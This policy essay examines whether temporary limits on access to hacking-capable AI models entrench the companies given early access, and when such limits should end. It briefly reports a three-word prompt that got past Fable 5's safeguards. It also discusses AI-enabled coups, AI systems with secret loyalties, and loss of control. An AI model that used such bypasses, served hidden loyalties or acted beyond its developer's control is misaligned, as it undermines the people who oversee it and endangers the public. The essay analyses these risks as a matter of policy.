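Alder and Birch are two invented security companies that are equally good at their work. Alder gets a new hacking model immediately, while Birch has to wait 12 months for the limit on access to end. By then Alder is selling a product built on the model, its engineers have a year's practice, and its customers have signed three-year contracts. Both companies now have the same model, but Birch still has to win customers away from Alder.

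### How a head start can outlast the limit

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, start building products on it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, report that this led to accusations of cronyism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been an early investor in Stripe. Vipra and Korinek worry that a developer could use early access to extend its market power from AI into its customers' industries.

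Whether a head start lasts depends partly on how fast the technology changes and the market grows. Vipra and Korinek thought AI was advancing in occasional jumps while its market grew quickly. Under those conditions, the first company keeps its lead only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. They expected rapid, sustained progress to favor companies that could invest even more at once. Fast progress might therefore displace the leader without helping small companies much.

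Early users also learn how to get good results. Mozilla, for example, got better at directing Mythos Preview with practice. This advantage may be brief, because Mozilla has described its methods publicly, and Anthropic offers trusted security teams the tools it built for Glasswing partners.

Customers may find it hard to change suppliers, and vetting can make it harder. To join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a security firm has to prove its identity and describe its work, and the higher tiers require evidence about its staff and security controls. The firm also needs separate approval for each service or product it offers its own customers. If another developer asks for similar proof, the firm has to start again. Suppose a competing model would save the firm $40,000 a year, but switching would cost $100,000, including the new vetting. The firm would take two and a half years to recover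 the cost.

A developer can also gain influence over rules that its competitors will have to follow. In April 2026 Anthropic invited other AI companies to join in "helping to set the standards for the industry." *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agreement that ended the June export controls also commits Anthropic to help develop standards for future models. That commitment may give Anthropic a say in its competitors' releases.

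Officials need advice from people who understand these models, and few people outside the developers do. But Vipra and Korinek warn that many compliance costs are fixed, so large companies can bear them more easily than small ones. Suppose a law required every developer of a strong hacking model to verify its users and monitor their work. Anthropic already does both. A startup would first have to build a system for doing so, and an open-weight developer couldn't comply at all, because it can't see who runs a downloaded copy. Unless the law had its own end date, it would keep favoring Anthropic after the original limit ended.

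### Using the restricted model to build the next one

Howard objects to the head start developers get because they can still use their own models. A distribution limit adds to this advantage by denying a model to rivals who would otherwise pay to use it.

Suppose the model lets its developer do 1.2 months of research every month, so the developer gains 0.2 months on its rivals. The rivals also close a tenth of the gap each month by hiring its staff and copying its published ideas. Then

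next month's lead = 0.9 × this month's lead + 0.2

When the limit ends, the rivals get the same help from the model, and the 0.2 disappears. The table gives the developer's lead in months.

| Months since the first limit began | One 12-month limit | A new limit always in force |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

After a single limit, the lead nearly disappears within two years. If a new limit always begins before the last one ends, the lead settles at about two months. The treadmill problem can therefore cause lock-in even when every limit ends on time.

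The result depends heavily on how fast rivals can copy. If they can't copy anything, a single 12-month limit leaves them 2.4 months behind permanently. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that developers were becoming more secretive, and that OpenAI had withheld even the size of GPT-4. But a rival with an equally good unreleased model of its own loses little when it can't use someone else's.

### Who got access in 2026?

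Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The list was sensible for defense because a fix in Windows or in Google's software protects huge numbers of people who never hear of Mythos.

The companies that Anthropic named as having access to the model had competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase was the only bank named. Anthropic didn't name the more than 40 other organizations with access, so a rival bank couldn't tell from the announcement how many of its competitors had the model.

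On June 2, Anthropic expanded the program from about 50 organizations to about 200. The additions came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a regional bank or a county hospital would rarely qualify, however weak its defenses, and would have to rely on its software suppliers. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check its choices.

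The new countries were friendly to the United States and included France, Germany, India and Japan, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). If this was ENISA's first access, the agency started about two months after the American launch partners.

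European authorities then depended on Washington as well as on Anthropic. The June export order shut out both allies and adversaries and affected many of Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes. When the government relaxed the order, American organizations got Mythos 5 back first.

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Developers profit from selective access too, because they can sell their strongest models without releasing them to the public.

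Companies can use approval as a selling point. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into protected zones, advertises that it was the first company in its specialty to announce its place in Anthropic's verification program. Buyers may not know that Anthropic reviews how an applicant plans to use its models, not the quality of the applicant's own products.

Small firms can now apply, though established ones can qualify more easily. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic requires a firm with neither to have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a document from recent client work. These checks make it harder for criminals to pose as testers. But a new firm may struggle to win the client work it needs to qualify if it doesn't already have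 the model.

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so it competes with some of the companies whose access it controls. Vipra and Korinek warned that a developer in this position may have an incentive to shut out competitors. Anthropic doesn't currently accept applications for outside products that let customers prompt the model directly. This rule alone doesn't show favoritism, because when Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security in August, it didn't let its own customers prompt the model directly either.

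### Amazon's part in the June order

Amazon was a Glasswing launch partner, and its cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. Gold reported that Amazon's warning preceded the export order. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. That account comes from two people familiar with Amazon and doesn't establish why Jassy raised the matter.

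The government and Anthropic disagree about what followed, and Fortune (2026) reports both sides. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said officials hadn't identified a specific concern.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined the technique and found that it was three words, "Fix this code." Kahn (2026) reports that she considered it easy to use but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it too. If she is right, the order hurt defenders more than it protected them.

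Fable 5 was open to the public, so any security researcher could have typed those three words, but few could have mentioned the result to the White House two days after launch. Whatever Jassy's reasons, a large company's warning can reach senior officials in a way that a small company's objection can't. A formal procedure would narrow that gap by letting anyone submit a written report, giving the developer a fixed time to answer it, and requiring officials to publish the reasons for any order that followed.

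Some companies complain more broadly about limits on defenders. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company in Anthropic's program, told SecurityBrief US that "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI." He was promoting his firm's new access, so he had a commercial reason to stress its value. The complaint is more persuasive once attackers can download a comparable open-weight model. Before then, they may also lack access to a model that capable.

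### Should the government pick the customers?

Later in June, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. About 20 partners got the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). According to Reuters, Altman had nothing against extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

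OpenAI was already choosing customers for its cyber models, so Altman's objection is about who should choose. A developer knows its model and its users, but it also wants revenue. The Straits Times article *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI worried about the developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who would have to wait. Those groups were also potential customers, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials may know more about foreign threats, but they can use approval to reward or punish companies.

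It is unclear how much officials decided. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared its partners' details with the authorities, but Altman wrote in an internal memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis," according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Two White House offices had pushed for a phased release. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed.

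Such discretion breeds suspicion even if officials act in good faith. The Decoder suggests that tension between Anthropic and the Pentagon probably contributed to the June order. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the government had labeled it a supply chain risk. But Sacks gave a security reason. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way, and honest officials have no good way to prove that they would.

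### Why favored users might seek renewal

The organizations that benefit from a limit may also have more reason to lobby than those it hurts. Suppose 200 approved security companies each earn an extra $500,000 a year because their competitors lack the model, while 100,000 other organizations each lose $2,000. The limit costs the losers $200 million and earns the winners $100 million, but each winner has 250 times as much at stake. When the limit comes up for renewal, an approved company can afford a lobbyist, while an excluded hospital may not respond to the consultation.

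Officials who approve customers may want the limit renewed too, because ending it would take away their influence over the companies. This motive and the fear of blame that kept nuclear information secret could together turn a review panel into a formality.

The events of 2026 only partly support these predictions. Organizations lobbied for access to Mythos Preview, which is different from lobbying to keep others out. OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 broadly within weeks, because a developer loses sales while it serves only 20 partners. Developers may therefore oppose the strictest limits but still be comfortable with a tiered program that lets them charge many approved customers.

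### Exclusive access and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more serious form of lock-in than market advantage. People who seize power have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. Highly capable AI systems could do the work of these people, so a very small group might be able to seize power without much human support.

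"AI-Enabled Coups" lists exclusive access as one of three dangers. Senior officials or the leaders of an AI company might be the only people with AI systems that surpass humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and they could use those systems to gain power until they were able to take over. The other two dangers, AI systems openly loyal to a single leader and systems with secret loyalties, can arise without a distribution limit.

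An expiry clause is weak protection against a coup, because people with access only need their advantage to last long enough to seize power. If a group could do that in three months, a 12-month limit would end too late, even if it ended on schedule. Once in power, the group could also cancel the expiry date and change other laws.

Davidson and colleagues write about systems much more capable than a model that finds software flaws. Glasswing also gave the same model to about 200 organizations in many countries, so access was far from exclusive. The argument applies better to a future system that only a few company executives and officials can use without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such capabilities with several independent parties, which could include legislatures, courts and outside auditors. Each additional party might leak or misuse the system, but giving access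 only to the government creates a different risk.

### Does turnover prevent lock-in?

On Epoch AI's capability index, the lead among AI developers changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Vipra and Korinek had described OpenAI as the clear market leader in 2023 and expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. The frequent changes are good evidence that a technical lead doesn't automatically become permanent.

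Changes in the lead are weaker evidence that newcomers can compete. If three companies take turns in first place, the lead can change 17 times while every other company remains shut out. Vipra and Korinek thought the market might end up with a few leading developers instead of one, with stronger competition among less capable models. Turnover within a small group fits that forecast. Counting how often a company joins the leading group after being outside it a year earlier would be more informative.

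The index also measures only models. A developer can fall to second place and still keep its contracts, the users trained on its products and its seat in talks about standards. Most of the 17 changes happened before the restrictions at issue here, since Anthropic announced Mythos only in April 2026. The count covers about 26 months without such restrictions and fewer than three with them.

Z.ai's rapid progress is more encouraging. Z.ai was not part of Glasswing, but in less than five months its GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The technical advantage that a limit protects may therefore be short-lived, at least for skills that other developers can train directly. Alder's lead over Birch could still last longer. Comparing the later growth of companies that had GPT-4 early with that of their competitors would be a useful test, but Vipra and Korinek wrote only six months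 after its release, too soon to make that comparison.

### What could keep the gains from lasting?

Giving more defenders access reduces each one's advantage over the rest. Anthropic's Defense Access is a large improvement on the original Glasswing in this respect, because an independent researcher with an ordinary paid account can apply by showing a government-issued photo ID. OpenAI and Anthropic could do more for small organizations by offering discounts, since a hospital that can't afford the model gains little from being allowed to use it.

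Wider access also creates more chances for misuse. Suppose one approved organization in 1,000 misuses the model or loses control of its account each year. The chance of at least one case in a year is about 5 percent with 50 organizations and 18 percent with 200. With 10,000, it is nearly certain. A developer can close an account once it notices the problem, so the risk may be acceptable for tools that check code, but it is much less acceptable for a system that can help someone attack a power grid.

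Published criteria help applicants and critics see why one firm got in and another didn't. In October, Anthropic published detailed requirements for in-house teams, government teams and testing firms, though it warns that meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. Critics would also need the number of applications and approvals, broken down by country and organization size. If 80 percent of large firms got in but only 20 percent of small ones, Anthropic would have to explain the difference.

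An independent body could choose the users, so that neither the developer nor a minister would decide which competitors to favor. If developers accepted its approval, a firm could also change suppliers without being vetted again. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organization with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but it didn't say that this organization would allocate access. The US government now helps review applications for the highest tier.

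When a developer can't serve everyone who qualifies, the body could choose by lottery among similar security companies, though it shouldn't leave a national power grid's access to chance. Lobbying would achieve little in a lottery. The results would also provide the missing evidence about lock-in. If 400 companies qualified for 200 places, researchers could compare the winners' sales with the losers' a year after the limit ended. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference would probably come from early access.

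Rejected applicants need a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, which helps if they forgot a document but not if they think the company applied its rules unfairly. Anthropic can also withdraw access for violations at its "sole discretion," and its rules mention no outside appeal. A hospital that loses access during an attack can't wait weeks for a hearing, so the appeal body would need the power to restore limited access within hours. Customers whom the government refuses, including foreign ones, should have the same right to appeal.

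These remedies do little about a developer that uses a restricted model to build the next one. A government could forbid that use, but inspectors would struggle to tell research on a successor from ordinary programming. It could instead require the developer to give rival developers and universities access on the same terms, which would remove the 0.2 months the developer gains each month in the invented example. But the rivals might then build the next dangerous model sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare for it.

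## When is a temporary limit better than a permanent one or none?

Even a limit that ends on time can leave approved companies with a lasting lead, so it has to work better than two simpler government policies: trying to keep a dangerous capability from the public permanently, or not restricting access and focusing on defenses instead.

### The case for lasting denial

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for keeping catastrophic AI capabilities away from terrorists. They think technology that mainly helps defenders should spread widely, but technology that mainly helps attackers should not if the harm could be catastrophic. If the harm would stay local, they call it debatable whether the technology should spread.

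They argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies may run unpatched software for decades. More spending on defense may not help. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily on a shield against nuclear missiles but never got one that worked well enough.

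Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several safeguards against terrorists. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, record each chip's location and send inspectors to check. Developers would guard their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, though probably not against a superpower's spies. Public models would refuse requests that could help someone make weapons, but verified virologists could still get such help for research. Countries would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

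Each barrier can stop some of what gets past the others, so none has to be perfect. Rival governments also have a reason to cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material, since neither country wanted terrorists to have it.

This would be hard to enforce for decades. Inspectors can watch a few giant computing clusters, but reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper each year. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon replies to Chan that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than traditional weapons because they lack a large, distinctive footprint. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage," in which attackers use whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. The United States therefore needs China's agreement to deny access, and a Chinese company published GLM-5.3.

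Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to deny access indefinitely. They set no end date, but they concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" to misuse and say it gives governments time to make society more resilient. Their case for denial therefore also depends on how defenders use that time.

### The case for few or no access limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would make resilience the main policy. A hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from an attack whether a person or a model wrote it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that denying access to models leaves society with a single point of failure. If someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model, the protection disappears everywhere at once, and a country that relied on it will have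 few other defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools on code that outsiders couldn't see. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and government action might have reduced the damage.

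The essay also gives a test for how extraordinary a government intervention is. It looks for three features:

- The government restricts people because of a harm that hasn't happened yet, especially when a less restrictive remedy exists.
- The burden falls on people who wouldn't cause the harm, such as developers and ordinary users.
- Officials bypass normal lawmaking, for example with an emergency order.

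The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models arguably had all three. If a legislature passed the specimen clause instead, the limit would avoid the third feature, and the requirement to publish evidence would partly address the first, but ordinary users would still lose access because of what other people might do.

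Resilience has a weakness too, because someone has to organize and pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at the necessary lawmaking, funding and coordination. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), basic security measures still protect many firms, but many midsize ones can't afford to keep up. If a government rejects access limits and then doesn't fund defenses, the public has neither form of protection.

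Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some limits. They write that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run," and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

### The case for a limit that ends

Delaying access to a capability is easier than denying it permanently because fewer developers have to cooperate, and for less time. Suppose three developers have a dangerous capability, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes it is 73 percent over one year and 4 percent over ten years. If falling costs raise the number of developers to ten, the chance is 35 percent over one year and almost zero over ten years.

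Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reach the same conclusion about AI models that can hack. They write in CyberScoop that access controls "can only ever be a temporary solution" (*Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, 2026).

A short delay can still reduce harm. An expert interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* says that limits may not stop the most determined attackers but can slow the spread of a capability and raise its cost. Elite government hackers may gain little from a new model, so the limit mainly delays the much larger group of people who couldn't carry out a sophisticated attack without such a model.

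Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The three camps therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. They disagree most about what to do if the delay ends before defenders are ready, which is most likely to happen in biology.

### Why biology is the hard case

A software company can send one fix to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine takes months to test, make and deliver, and each person then needs time to build immunity.

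The biologist Kevin Esvelt told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. A vaccine that took 100 days to develop would have come too late for those people, and Esvelt expects a deliberately released virus to spread even faster.

The research institute RAND concluded in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) that biology currently favors attackers, according to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Defenders have more money and better facilities, but that advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

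But an epidemic depends on people infecting one another, and defenders can interrupt that without knowing which virus is coming. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If cleaner indoor air halves transmission, the number falls to 1.5. If masks then prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks even though neither measure works perfectly.

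*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes combining several such defenses. Companies would screen all orders for custom-made DNA, and laboratories would routinely sequence samples to catch unfamiliar pathogens early. Essential workers would have reliable respirators. Overhead germicidal lights, which Esvelt says appear harmless to people, could remove more than 90 percent of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds. Faster vaccine reviews would shorten the time people have to rely on these measures.

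Cost estimates depend on how much protection people want. Esvelt thinks his program would cost a tiny fraction of existing defense budgets. Shulman considers a much worse threat that would require the strictest laboratory precautions across the economy. He guesses that some rich countries could manage this with years of warning, but only with spending on the scale of the Second World War.

The danger itself is also in dispute. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Few experts want to commit mass murder, but AI might give expert skills to someone who does. Such a person would still need equipment, materials and practice, though the Belfer Center at Harvard judges that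 these physical obstacles are weakening.

Governments may still have time to prepare. In August 2026, the lead author on a RAND report about AI-enabled biological attacks said most of the dangerous thresholds hadn't been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Four conditions

The choice between no limit, a temporary limit and lasting denial depends on four quantities:

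- *D* is the defense lead time in months.
- *E* is how many months a limit can keep the capability from attackers before they get an equivalent elsewhere.
- *h* is the expected harm per month while attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready.
- *c* is the monthly cost of withholding the capability from everyone else.

If attackers would otherwise get the capability at once, a limit of *L* months has a total cost of

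h × max(0, D − min(L, E)) + c × L

Each extra month of the limit costs *c*. It prevents harm of *h* only if defenders still aren't ready and attackers still have no equivalent. So if *h* is greater than *c*, the best length is

L = min(D, E)

If *h* is less than *c*, it is best to have no limit. A worthwhile limit should therefore end when defenders are ready or when attackers get an equivalent, whichever comes first. A permanent limit is best only if defenders will never be ready and the limit can hold indefinitely.

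| Condition | Favors no limit | Favors a temporary limit | Favors lasting denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defense catch up? | It already has | Yes, given time | No |
| Can the limit be enforced? | No | For months or a few years | For as long as the danger lasts |
| How bad is one failure? | Minor | Serious but recoverable | Catastrophic |
| How costly is delay? | High | Moderate | Low |

Who should have to prove their case also depends on how much harm one failure could do. Officials can learn from a wave of hospital break-ins and protect the next hospital, but they can't undo a pandemic. If a capability could cause a pandemic, it makes sense to ask the people who want to end the limit to show that ending it is safe, provided the limit is narrow.

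Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using this formula to make the decision. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis and can differ by orders of magnitude, and that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on grounds they can reasonably reject. The formula doesn't address that objection, because it treats lost freedom as one more harm to weigh.

### A cyber capability: writing exploits

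Suppose software makers need nine months to prepare for a model that writes exploits, but attackers can download an equivalent after five. Suppose also that the harm is $100 million a month and that withholding the model costs $30 million a month. The five months are close to the real gap between Mythos and GLM-5.3, but the other figures are invented.

| Length of limit | Harm from attacks | Cost of withholding | Total |
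|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 million | $0 | $900 million |
| 5 months | $400 million | $150 million | $550 million |
| 9 months | $400 million | $270 million | $670 million |
| 24 months | $400 million | $720 million | $1,120 million |

After month five, a longer limit prevents no more harm. By month 17 it has cost more than having no limit at all.

By this reasoning, the case for limiting Mythos's ability to write exploits was good in April 2026 but weak after GLM-5.3 was released in late August. Limits on Mythos's other skills could reasonably last until a downloadable model matched those skills too.

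Hendrycks and colleagues treat slow patching, such as by water utilities, as a reason for denial. But denial isn't possible if attackers can get an equivalent in five months, however slowly the utilities patch. Hendrycks and colleagues' own argument also exempts frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser.

A limit on exploits also leaves other kinds of attack unaffected. According to Verizon data cited by Axios, attackers exploited a vulnerability in only about a quarter of incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees.

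### A biological capability: helping a novice make a pathogen

A permanent limit makes more sense when a model could guide a novice through making a known dangerous virus. Defenses may take years, and one failure could kill millions. Withholding this help would do little harm, because few people need it and a developer can verify the virologists who do. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a similarly narrow proposal to protect only the riskiest data used to train biological models and leave the rest open. However, a permanent limit may be impossible to enforce, because a ban on publishing the weights of expert-level virology models would bind only the countries that joined it.

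A temporary limit may reach its expiry date just as a similar open-weight model appears, with no defensive milestone in reach. Lifting the whole limit may then lead public chatbots to start helping people who would never have managed to run the open model, but extending all of it may deny many researchers a useful tool for little gain in safety.

The formula assumes that a limit achieves nothing once attackers can download an equivalent. If it still prevents a share *f* of the harm, it is worth keeping while

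f × h > c

In the exploit example, the limit would have to prevent more than 30 percent of the remaining harm to justify its cost. If a narrow biological safeguard costs only $2 million a month and the expected harm is again $100 million, preventing 2 percent is enough. Nobody has measured the share it would actually prevent, but at this cost it doesn't have to stop many people.

The broad restriction on who may use the model should therefore end on the expiry date. A separate law, with its own evidence and a scheduled vote, should still require public models to refuse to help make dangerous pathogens. Esvelt wants to restrict dangerous biological information and materials until reliable ways to contain a pandemic exist throughout the world. That milestone fits the danger, but it has no date, so without a scheduled vote a government could neglect the defenses and keep the restrictions forever.

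The same date should trigger funding for DNA screening, respirators, cleaner air and vaccine production. Officials should also have to announce that the capability is public and defenses aren't ready, so nobody mistakes the end of the limit for a sign of safety. They could prepare these steps when the limit begins, since they would already know that defenders might not finish in time.

### Loss of control

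These arguments concern people who misuse AI. A limit on distribution does much less to protect against loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. That danger can begin on the developer's own computers, before any outsider has access.

Toner explicitly leaves this problem out of her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for.

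Narayanan and Kapoor consider such an outcome speculative but accept that preparing for it can conflict with preparing for misuse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain an uncontrolled system, but could also make society more dependent on those companies. Open models might help more people defend themselves against misuse, but could make an uncontrolled system harder to contain. An expiry date based on how soon hospitals can protect themselves doesn't resolve that conflict, because hospitals' readiness doesn't affect whether a developer can control its next model.
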